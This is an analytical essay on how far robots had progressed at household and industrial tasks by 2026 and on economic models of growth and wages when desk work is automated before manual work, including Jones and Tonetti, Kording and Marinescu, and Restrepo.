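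According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure had trained the model on the same three chores elsewhere, but it had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. The test therefore shows that a robot can do a familiar chore in a new house, but it did not test whether the robot could learn a new chore there.

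Figure also tested a second model that was identical except that it had not been trained on Index, the company's collection of recordings of human behaviour. That model completed 9 percent of trials. This is good evidence that recordings of people can help robots, but the comparison exaggerates how much. The second model started from random settings, while developers usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text, as Figure did with its previous model. A comparison with such a network would show how much Index adds to what developers already have.

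智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Figure's videos, in which a robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. The robot also missed an object, changed its angle and got it on the second try.

A success rate of 56 percent is too low for a household product. If success on each of the three chores were independent, a robot would complete all three in only 18 percent of homes. Rivière and Denain suggest that robots would need to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability to create a large consumer market, even at around $20,000 each.

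Laundry automation is further along outside the home. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a 99.4 percent success rate. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60 percent of a person's, which looks generous, since 850 napkins in a day is about one every 100 seconds. DYNA's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent met the required quality. A household robot would instead have to fold a basket of mixed clothes. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reports 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans, which took its robot at least ten times as long as a person.

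Cleaning a kitchen is more varied work. Different robots have loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters and scrubbed a greasy pan, but by February 2026 none had cleaned a whole kitchen after a meal. Loki Robotics says its wheeled robots have cleaned campuses and offices in eight-hour shifts for over six months, though people often had to take over by remote control, and the robots took about ten times as long as a person to take out a bag of rubbish.

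### Why one benchmark gives 89 percent and another 12

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites two benchmark scores from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. By early 2026, the best method on RLBench succeeded 89.4 percent of the time, while the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K fully completed 12.4 percent of the tasks.

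Task length alone could account for a gap of this size between RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K. Both benchmarks run in simulation, so real friction or cloth doesn't explain the difference. RLBench consists of short tasks in a controlled setting, such as opening a drawer. BEHAVIOR-1K is built around 1,000 household activities, many of which require a robot to move between rooms and handle several objects in turn. A robot that succeeded at 89.4 percent of short steps would complete 19 in a row only 12 percent of the time (0.894¹⁹ ≈ 0.12). This calculation is a simplification, because a robot can sometimes retry a step and some steps are harder than others.

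A robot's score also depends on the scoring rule. The best model in the PhAIL test moved 48.5 percent of the items. If the organisers had counted only runs in which it moved all eight items, its score would have been 0.3 percent, assuming each item had the same independent chance of being moved.

Success rates also depend on who chooses the tasks. Figure picked the three chores on which Helix 2.5 scored 56 percent in September and trained the model for them, so the result was not a fourfold improvement on BEHAVIOR-1K's 12.4 percent. GEN-1's 99 percent is also for tasks its developer chose. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges admits he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots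 did both without one within months. Yet Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded only about 52 percent of the time across these challenges, and it took about five times as long as a person to turn a key. A video of one success can show that a robot is able to do a task, but employers also need to know how often it fails.

Independent tests are rare partly because they take a lot of work. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that somebody has to put the objects back after every run. It also describes a shared ranking called RoboArena. Some teams volunteered to compare models for it but often didn't finish their evaluations.

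### Manual work by how far robots have got

The table sorts manual work by the state of the evidence in late 2026. Some entries are single tasks within a job, because robots have taken over very few whole jobs.

| State in 2026 | Work | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Robots already pay | Spot welding and car painting; carrying shelves in warehouses; unloading boxes; folding identical towels for laundries; vacuuming floors and mowing lawns | The same motion repeats for hours, the objects vary little and most failures are cheap |
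| In trials or early use | Stowing and picking from packed shelves; sorting parcels with humanoids; fetching car parts; feeding fabric to sewing machines; tidying homes | Robots usually succeed but are slow or need too much help |
| Barely touched | Final assembly of cars; furniture assembly; cooking; cleaning a whole kitchen; most building and repair work | Many different steps, surroundings that change and mistakes that are hard to undo |

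Amazon's stowing and picking arms are the hardest to classify. Rivière and Denain describe this work as fully commercial, and Amazon is buying more arms, which suggests it expects them to pay for themselves. But in early 2025 people still took over perhaps a quarter of Vulcan's requests, so the arms were sharing the job with people rather than replacing them. Amazon can use arms that need this much help because it already has pickers nearby to take the shelves the robot can't handle. A small warehouse that bought one arm would have to keep a picker on duty for those shelves.

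Companies are testing robots that feed fabric and fetch car parts because factory robots don't need to adapt much, so higher speed alone could make these tasks profitable. Faster arms would help much less in homes, where Figure's robots failed more than two chores in five. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) lists another industrial pilot, of Agility's robots at the farm-machinery maker AGCO.

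Building sites also have some specialised robots that lay bricks, demolish walls and survey the ground, but each does one step and people do the rest. Rivière and Denain think fully automating even these steps would be major progress, because the United States has a severe shortage of skilled construction workers and the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. A site changes every day as the building goes up, so a contractor can't arrange it around a robot the way Amazon arranges a warehouse.

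## How far output can grow while some tasks still need people

Software can already draw up plans, price materials and fill in permit forms, but people still do nearly all the building. Suppose a small firm finishes one house a month. Six of its people design the houses and handle the paperwork, and four build them. A program then takes over the desk work and does it instantly and for free. If the six designers leave, the firm still finishes one house a month, because the four builders had no spare time. If the designers instead become equally good builders, the firm has ten builders and finishes 2.5 houses a month. A better design program can't raise that number unless it reduces the building work each house needs.

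Building is the bottleneck in this firm, which economists also call a weak link. Its limited supply holds back total output no matter how much design is available. Real houses take far more labour to build than to design. The six-to-four split is closer to that of the whole economy if Kording and Marinescu's telework figure of 60 percent is a fair guide to desk work, but that figure is probably too high.

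Extra design work can sometimes replace building work. With unlimited free design work, the firm could plan every house around wall panels that a factory cuts to size, which would save hours on site. The easier it is to replace building work with design work, the higher the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### The production function

Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. It is a kind of average of the amounts of all the tasks, and when σ is below 1 the scarce tasks pull the average down more than the plentiful ones pull it up. In symbols:

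Y = (Σ aᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and aᵢ is the task's importance, with the aᵢ adding up to 1. "Constant" means that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of tasks becomes.

At σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ). With two equally important tasks and one unit of each, Y is 1. Increasing the first task to ten units raises Y to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. A million units raise it to almost 2, and no amount raises it above 2. As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the amount of the scarcest task, as in the building firm. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task makes output unlimited.

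### The ceiling on output

Now let an economy have many equally important tasks and L workers spread evenly over them, each producing one unit. Every Yᵢ equals L, and so does Y. Then a share s of the tasks becomes free and unlimited. Because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, an infinite Yᵢ raised to that power is zero, and the free tasks drop out of the sum. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets L/(1−s) of them, and output is:

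Y = [(1−s) × (L/(1−s))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1−s)^(1/(σ−1))

Output therefore rises by the factor (1−s)^(1/(σ−1)). If the workers can't move, each remaining task still has L workers, and the factor is (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)). Moving them multiplies output by a further 1/(1−s), whatever the value of σ, which is a factor of 2.5 when 60 percent of tasks are free.

| σ | Output if workers can't move | Output if all of them move |
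|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 6.25 times |
| 0.61 | 4.2 times | 10.5 times |
| 0.8 | 39 times | 98 times |

The ceiling on output depends heavily on the last few tasks. At σ = 0.5, halving the share of tasks that still need people quadruples the ceiling. It is 100 times the original output when 90 percent of tasks are free and 10,000 times when 99 percent are. With σ close to 0, the ceilings are only 10 and 100 times the original output.

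These are levels of output, not growth rates. An economy that took 20 years to reach 6.25 times its starting output would grow by about 9.6 percent a year, and one that reached 2.5 times would grow by about 4.7 percent. After that, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks. The ceiling can rise, since tools that double a builder's speed would double it. The formula also assumes that a former designer builds as well as a builder, so it overstates how far output can grow, at least for the first few years.

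### Infinite software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones uses software to show how much the tasks that still need people can limit output. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert.

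Suppose everything software now does became free and unlimited, while everything else stayed the same. If a small share s of national income is spent on those tasks, the formula for workers who can't move gives a gain of roughly s × σ/(1−σ). Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so the country would be about 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5 and less than 1 percent richer at σ = 0.3.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because it covers only more of what software already does. It doesn't cover software taking over new tasks, such as legal drafting now done by lawyers. To estimate that effect, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work receives half of all pay, or a third of GDP, and that all of it becomes free. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. In a similar example from Jones's later journal article, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest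 for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

Both calculations leave the displaced workers out of production. If the cognitive workers in the first example moved to the remaining tasks and doubled the labour there, output would rise by about 48 percent under the same production function, even with no additional machinery. That is still a modest gain from making cognitive work free, but it is more than twice the published figure, so the gain depends a good deal on whether people can change jobs.

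### Evidence that σ is below 1

Nobody records how much of each task an economy performs, so researchers estimate σ indirectly. Jones and Tonetti rely mostly on studies of how easily machines and workers overall can replace each other. One review of these studies arrives at an average of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in these studies could respond to wage changes partly by automating more tasks, so machines and workers look easier to swap than tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits and use 0.3. Bessen's estimates for weaving alone were lower, at 0.09 to 0.15.

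Spending on computers is more direct evidence. If σ is below 1 and one input becomes much cheaper, buyers use more of it but spend less on it in total. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computers also took on new tasks in those years, which should have pushed the share up, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that σ is below 1. The figures date from 2024 and miss most of the later spending on AI data centres.

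A similar thing has happened between industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for healthcare and education. Those services have been hard to make more efficient, so their relative prices have risen and they take up more of people's income, which economists call the Baumol effect. The article cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across American industries had slowed overall productivity growth.

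Researchers who model rapid growth from AI also mostly put σ below 1, but higher than Jones and Tonetti do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports values between 0.5 and 0.67 in three such models and uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If 60 percent of tasks become free and all the workers who did them move to the remaining tasks, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 nearly triples the ceiling on output. For AI research, where the inputs are computing power and researchers, estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

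Barnett used the sudden move to online work during the pandemic to suggest an optimistic σ of 10 between remote and in-person work, and a pessimistic one of 0.5. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold under the optimistic value and between 1.5-fold and threefold under the pessimistic one. *Comment on Barnett 2025* objects that a σ estimated from small shifts can't be applied to such a large one. Two kinds of work may replace each other easily at first, while firms move whatever is easiest to move, and hardly at all later. This is a good objection to any single value of σ, including 0.3, but it weakens high estimates more because the easy substitutions come first.

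### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti apply this production function to American economic history. They start from total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines can't account for. In private business it grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. To measure how much of this growth came from automation, they needed a record of which tasks machines had taken over and when, but none exists.

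They had ChatGPT's Deep Research mode list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry that existed both in 1950 and today, then estimate how automated each task was at intervals of about a decade. By these estimates, the average task in private business was 33 percent automated in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

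In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, automating a task adds to growth only through the machine's improvement after the switch. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines earned 35 percent of business income on average, so this faster improvement added about 1.3 points of growth a year (0.35 × 3.6), slightly more than the whole increase in productivity.

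Then they rerun history with the list of automated tasks frozen in 1950. Machines keep improving just as fast, but only at what they could already do. Their output becomes so cheap that their share of income falls from about a third to almost nothing by 2023, compared with 42 percent in reality, and each further improvement adds less to productivity. Productivity growth falls by 87 percent, so productivity rises by about 12 percent over the 73 years instead of 140 percent. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced later productivity growth by 57 percent in car manufacturing and by half in retail and software.

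#### The weakest inputs

In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true pace of automation was half the chatbot's estimate, the lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that freezing automation would have done much economic harm. In the printed instructions for the motor industry, they even ask the chatbot to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the prompt for agriculture. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

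The 87 percent also varies with σ, falling to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rising to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. It depends, too, on the untested assumption that the next tasks to be automated take at least as much labour as the average task people still do.

The results have changed between versions too. In the January version, freezing automation removed essentially all productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half, though possibly by a different definition. The 87 percent comes from the late March version. Automation seems likely to have contributed a large part of growth since 1950, but the estimates of its precise share are unreliable.

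### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces new ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have in private business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their annual rate of improvement was 9.5 percentage points higher than people's.

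| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Outcome | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2% | Incomes become infinite just before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The equations stop making sense at the point where they give infinite income, which could not happen. The fast case also starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual American rate, so it is better read as an extreme than as a forecast.

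For each speed, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow case, the choice of assumption makes no visible difference for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, and sinks towards 0.5 percent a year if people keep 3 percent of tasks. That 0.5 percent is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, and they chose it by introspection.

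The slow case is also just short of the point where growth feeds on itself without limit. In the model, that happens if a number called Φ is above 1, and the slow case has 0.95. By the paper's rough formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 with everything else unchanged would put Φ at 1.3. The January version already had Φ above 1. The model is therefore weak evidence on whether growth eventually explodes, but the slow start appears in every version.

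A newer version from May 2026 lowers σ to 0.2, yet growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. In slides for a talk Jones gave that month, the slow case hardly changed, with growth still only about 3 percent at the last date marked.

### Whether people can design around bottlenecks

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts make different forecasts mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expect AI to improve. Much of the disagreement about economic effects concerns bottlenecks.

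Some critics accept the production function but expect automation to come sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030. Once no task needs human labour, the value of σ no longer matters for it. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a confused dementia patient through the night and rewiring a renovated building as tasks likely to stay with people for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and argues that Jones and Tonetti couldn't have detected a change of pace because their data end between 2017 and 2023.

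That last point is correct, but the date is much harder to defend. It depends on AI's rapid gains on software tasks carrying over to physical ones, and in September 2026 robots in the best household test completed three familiar chores 56 percent of the time. Rewiring an old building involves handling cables, working in hidden spaces and avoiding mistakes that can start a fire. Still, a critic who is wrong by ten years about robots would be right about much of the rest, because the simulations depend heavily on when the last tasks are automated.

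In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so the last tasks are always slow. Real companies choose what to work on. When building holds up everything else, whoever finds a way to speed it up makes a fortune, so research should move there. Coey also objects that the model has either a person or a machine do each task. People often do a task better with a machine, which would raise the productivity of labour exactly where it is scarce.

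Theory gives some support to the argument about incentives. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, when tasks are complements, more investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. A low σ thus means that a bottleneck limits output more but also attracts more effort to remove it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Two practical examples also support the argument: cotton breeders changed the plant until a machine could pick it, and Tesla stopped fitting the mats its robots couldn't pick up.

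The best reply to Coey is that the incentive to automate bottlenecks is not new, and that while it affects where people look for solutions, it doesn't guarantee they will find an affordable one. Inventors had a strong incentive to mechanise cotton picking from the middle of the nineteenth century, and it took them about a hundred years. Jones and Tonetti's measurements already reflect whatever effort companies have put into bottlenecks since 1950, and they show that the pace of automation has been steady, or slightly slower since 2000. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer.

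The new factor might be the supply of researchers. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, meaning programs that a company can run more copies of by buying more computers. They would relieve every bottleneck that consists of desk work, including much of the engineering that goes into robots. They can't hang a door, so their value to the building firm would depend on how quickly they could design a machine that can, or a house that needs less work on site. The critics have the stronger case here, because Jones and Tonetti's model includes research that speeds up automation but not a sudden jump in the number of researchers.

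Even then, other resources would be scarce. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. For example, a firm whose robots built houses around the clock would soon have to compete for land.

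## Wages and the movement of workers when desk work is automated first

When the building firm automated its design work, it could build more houses only if its designers became builders. The effect on builders' pay is less obvious, because automated design makes each builder more valuable, but six designers looking for building jobs make builders easier to replace.

### Two sectors and one wage

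Kording and Marinescu put both forces into one model, which divides the economy into a physical sector and a desk sector. Capital in the physical sector consists of buildings, vehicles and machines. The desk sector uses AI capital, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. All workers are identical, and they move between the sectors until both pay the same wage. Software can take over desk tasks completely, but the model has no robots that could do the same for physical tasks.

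With the baseline values filled in, the equations are:

Y = (0.2 × P^ρ + 0.8 × D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

P = (0.7 × Kp^ρ + 0.3 × Lp^ρ)^(1/ρ)

D = (s^(1−r) × Ka^r + (1−s)^(1−r) × Ld^r)^(0.94/r)

Y is total output, P is physical output and D is desk output. Physical capital, Kp, stays at 1.38 and AI capital, Ka, at 9. Lp and Ld are the shares of workers in physical and desk work, which add up to 1, and s is the share of desk tasks that software has taken over. The exponent ρ is (σ−1)/σ, or about −0.67 with σ at 0.6, so physical and desk output are complements. The exponent r comes from the same formula and is 0.55. Its σ is much higher, at 2.2, because one desk task can replace another fairly easily. The 0.94 means that doubling everything in the desk sector slightly less than doubles its output.

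Some of these values have better support than others. The 0.6 comes from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, since nobody has measured this value for physical and desk work. Kording and Marinescu chose the weights of 0.2 and 0.7 "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". The rise and fall in pay is therefore a possible result of the model rather than a finding from data.

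In the baseline, the wage simplifies to:

w = 0.06 × (Y/Lp)^(1/0.6)

Automation raises wages by increasing total output, Y, but lowers them by moving people into physical work, which increases the physical workforce, Lp. Wages rise as long as Y grows by a larger percentage than Lp. In an interview with Penn Today, Marinescu compares the crowding to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

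Solving the equations gives this path:

| Desk tasks automated | Workers in physical work | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 14% | 48% | 3.1 | 131 |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9 | 133 |
| 50% | 72% | 4.6 | 131 |
| 70% | 82% | 5.2 | 125 |
| 90% | 93% | 5.6 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.8 | 108 |

By the end, output is 5.8 times its starting level, but 5.5 times as many people are doing physical work with the same equipment. Pay is only 8 percent higher than at the start, and the labour share has fallen from 86 to 16 percent. Most of the extra income goes to the owners of AI and physical capital.

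The model's path is a poor guide to where wages are now. Kording and Marinescu suggest that software may have automated about 14 percent of desk tasks by 2018, judging by the decline of routine office jobs. At that point in the model, wages are within two points of their peak and almost half of all workers do physical work, although the calibration started from survey data in which only about 30 percent did.

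The model is more useful for identifying what to watch. Automation can lower wages only if it also reduces the share of workers in desk jobs. (In a popular article, Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, write that this share must rise, which reverses the result in their paper.)

### When wages don't fall

The outcome depends heavily on how easily desk output can replace physical output, for example when a video lesson replaces a class. With everything else at baseline, full automation of desk work gives:

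| σ between desk and physical output | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 127 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 63 |

A higher σ raises output but lowers pay, because buyers can do without the physical work that people have moved into. Kording and Marinescu point out that promoting online substitutes for in-person services could therefore make the economy larger but workers poorer, at least while automation is under way.

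If physical capital were twice as large throughout, wages would end 33 percent above their starting point instead of 8 percent, because workers leaving desk jobs would have more equipment to work with. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest subsidising investment in physical capital, which they think would be easier to target than a tax on AI that replaces workers.

The fall also disappears if AI capital keeps growing. In another simulation, software takes over all desk tasks within five years while AI capital doubles every six months, so it grows about a thousandfold. Wages rise throughout and then level off. In the equations, their limit is 7.3 times the starting wage, with output at 18 times its starting level. If AI capital doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly but still don't fall. If σ is also raised to 1.33, wages dip before full automation and then grow without limit,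 because plentiful desk output can make up for scarce physical output.

The hump in the baseline thus depends on AI capital staying fixed while software spreads through every desk job. Kording and Marinescu intend that case to describe a short, rapid burst of automation. Growing AI capital is the better assumption for a change lasting many years, since companies keep adding computers and making their software more efficient. The sevenfold pay rise is still hard to believe, because it depends on the chosen weights and on every displaced worker finding a physical job.

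### Whether desk workers can move

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that they leave out the cost of changing jobs and the differences between workers, which matter a great deal in their own equations. If software took over all desk work at the baseline values and desk workers couldn't move to physical jobs, the 18 percent of workers already in those jobs would earn 8.9 times their old pay, and everyone else would earn nothing. If half the desk workers moved, physical workers would earn 2.2 times the old wage, and 41 percent of the workforce would still have no pay. Workers would all earn the 8 percent more shown in the table only if every desk worker moved.

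Total pay would be highest, at 62 percent above its starting level, if nobody moved from desk jobs to physical work. Employers will pay much more for physical workers when they are scarce, so each newcomer lowers existing workers' pay by more in total than the newcomer earns. Output is higher when people move, but the gain goes to the owners of capital. A model that assumes free movement therefore understates inequality between workers and can understate how much builders and electricians would gain.

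Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, give a formula for the effect of mobility. When a technology makes an occupation's work cheaper, the occupation's relative wage changes by this fraction of the change in cost:

(σ − ψ)/(σ + κ − 1)

Here σ measures how easily machines replace workers within the occupation, ψ how strongly demand responds to a lower price, and κ how easily people change occupation. Suppose σ is 3 and ψ is 1. With κ at 2, a 10 percent fall in cost lowers the occupation's relative pay by about 5 percent. With κ at 10, pay falls by less than 2 percent, because more people leave and spread the loss to workers elsewhere. If ψ is above σ, the occupation's relative pay rises instead.

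Carpena and Galle estimate that people typically move more easily within a group of occupations than between groups, and less easily as they get older. When they apply their model to language models, real wages rise in every occupation, but least for administrative services and scientific technicians. Pay in less exposed occupations is also affected substantially, which supports the idea of crowding. However, their two groups are routine and nonroutine occupations, not desk and manual ones. A bookkeeper who becomes an assembly worker could therefore count as moving within a group, so the estimates don't show how easily people move from desk work to manual work.

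Workers' skills also limit their movement between jobs. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models workers who have several kinds of skill, learn on the job and face obstacles to switching occupation. In the model, AI can take over tasks, make people faster at them, or make the tasks easier for less skilled people. With moderate AI progress, administrative jobs decline sharply while construction and manufacturing become more important. Average wages rise 28 percent, and the gap between high and low earners narrows. Manual and mathematical skills keep much of their value, while verbal skills lose the most.

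Even so, more jobs in an occupation need not mean higher relative pay. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most, because AI makes the work easier and more people can do it. Kording and Marinescu's model leaves out this cause of crowding. The average gain in Althoff and Reichardt's model also drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent when they include the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers.

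Records of American retraining programmes give some direct evidence that workers can move into different occupations. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, compared people who took publicly funded training with similar people who received only help finding a job. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed work. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the highly exposed workers were commonly customer service workers, cashiers and office clerks, while the least exposed tended to be movers, truck drivers and packagers. The results are encouraging for clerks, but they don't show that a lawyer could become an electrician, or that training would raise earnings as much if millions of people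 took it at once.

Most workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI are relatively well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations on characteristics that help people through a job change. It finds that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter are better placed than the median, while almost 11 million are not.

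Manual work can also become a larger share of employment without gaining any jobs. The economist Bryan Seegmiller's model predicts that blue-collar jobs will make up more of the jobs that remain, but their number won't necessarily rise, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* This can't happen in Kording and Marinescu's model because everyone in it always has work.

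### Wages capped by the cost of computation

Kording and Marinescu write that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labour. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a different conclusion about the same extreme. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computation. The amount of work done on each task is:

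X = L + Q/α

Computing capacity, Q, is limited at any moment but grows without end. Doing the work of one unit of human labour, L, takes α units of that capacity, so an employer will pay a person no more for the work than the capacity would cost.

Suppose computation costs $2 a unit and replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes 20 units. A customer would then pay a plumber at most $40 an hour. If the plumber could also answer emails, and replacing an hour of that work took 3 units, it would pay at most $6 an hour. People can earn the most from whichever of their tasks takes the most computation to replace. If plumbing takes far more than email, as Moravec's paradox suggests, people who can do both should become plumbers.

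Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without becoming ever more expensive. Examples of bottleneck work include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, and maintaining infrastructure. Hospitality, crafts, design and customer support may be supplementary.

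All bottleneck work is eventually automated in the model. If only people did the plumbing while everything else grew with computing capacity, plumbing would become scarcer and more valuable. At some point, an hour of it would be worth more than the computation needed to replace the plumber, and machines would start doing it. Supplementary work may never become valuable enough to automate. Waiters might keep their jobs after machines start doing the plumbing, but they would earn less than the cost of the machines that could replace them.

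Much manual labour, including building, repair and growing food, is bottleneck work, so under this theory it has no lasting protection from automation. The jobs given as examples of supplementary work may not last either, because a task stays with people only if replacing them costs more than the work is worth. Software already answers customers' questions, for example, because that takes little computation.

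Restrepo concludes that total wages end up higher than before AGI. If a representative group of workers left the AGI economy and produced everything without AI, as people did before, they would earn what they used to earn. If that were more than they contributed to the AGI economy, total output would rise when they left, which can't happen if the economy was already producing as much as it could. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing capacity keeps growing while the number of people doesn't.

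This could take a long time, even by Restrepo's figures. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all computers together perform about 10²¹, so existing machines have the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. One estimate puts the ultimate limit at 10⁵⁴ operations a second, far more than all human brains combined.

How wages change during automation depends on which resource is scarce. If computing capacity is scarce, companies automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If capacity is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task, the people who do it can earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when someone works out how. The second case resembles manual labour in 2026, since companies would like to automate much of it but lack capable robots.

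Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, compares these temporary premiums to pay in the American building trades. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn an average of about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 percent more than on other sites, according to the hiring platform Skillit. The comparison is loose because AI companies are increasing demand for electricians by building data centres. Electricians' pay could therefore rise even if no desk workers lose their jobs, and it could fall when the building boom ends, even if robots still can't wire a building.

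### What the model assumes about robots

Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines and hardware physical work needs. Where appropriate, he treats Q as a bundle of energy and computing capacity. His slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, mention this hardware only by adding "(+ actuators)" to the computation that does physical work. Actuators are the motors and other parts that make a machine move.

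This assumes that suitable robots exist, that companies can make as many as they want, and that the cost of energy and computation includes the cost of the robots. It also treats robots as interchangeable. The same computer can review contracts and then design kitchens, but a robot arm in a warehouse can't mend a pipe across town.

A version of the model with scarce robots would replace Q/α with either the work that the computing capacity could direct or the work that the available robots could carry out, whichever was smaller. If robots were the constraint, more computation would not increase the amount of that task done until it led to better or cheaper robots. Restrepo's long-run result would still hold if robots also became plentiful, because it describes a limit and gives no date for reaching it. But while desk work is automated and manual labour is not, the number of capable robots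 would determine the cap on manual workers' pay.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that materials, space and energy may hold back growth even when computation can replace every worker. People may also prefer that humans perform some services, such as professional sport. They add that this preference matters less for growth than it seems, because output may keep growing even if AI doesn't automate every task.

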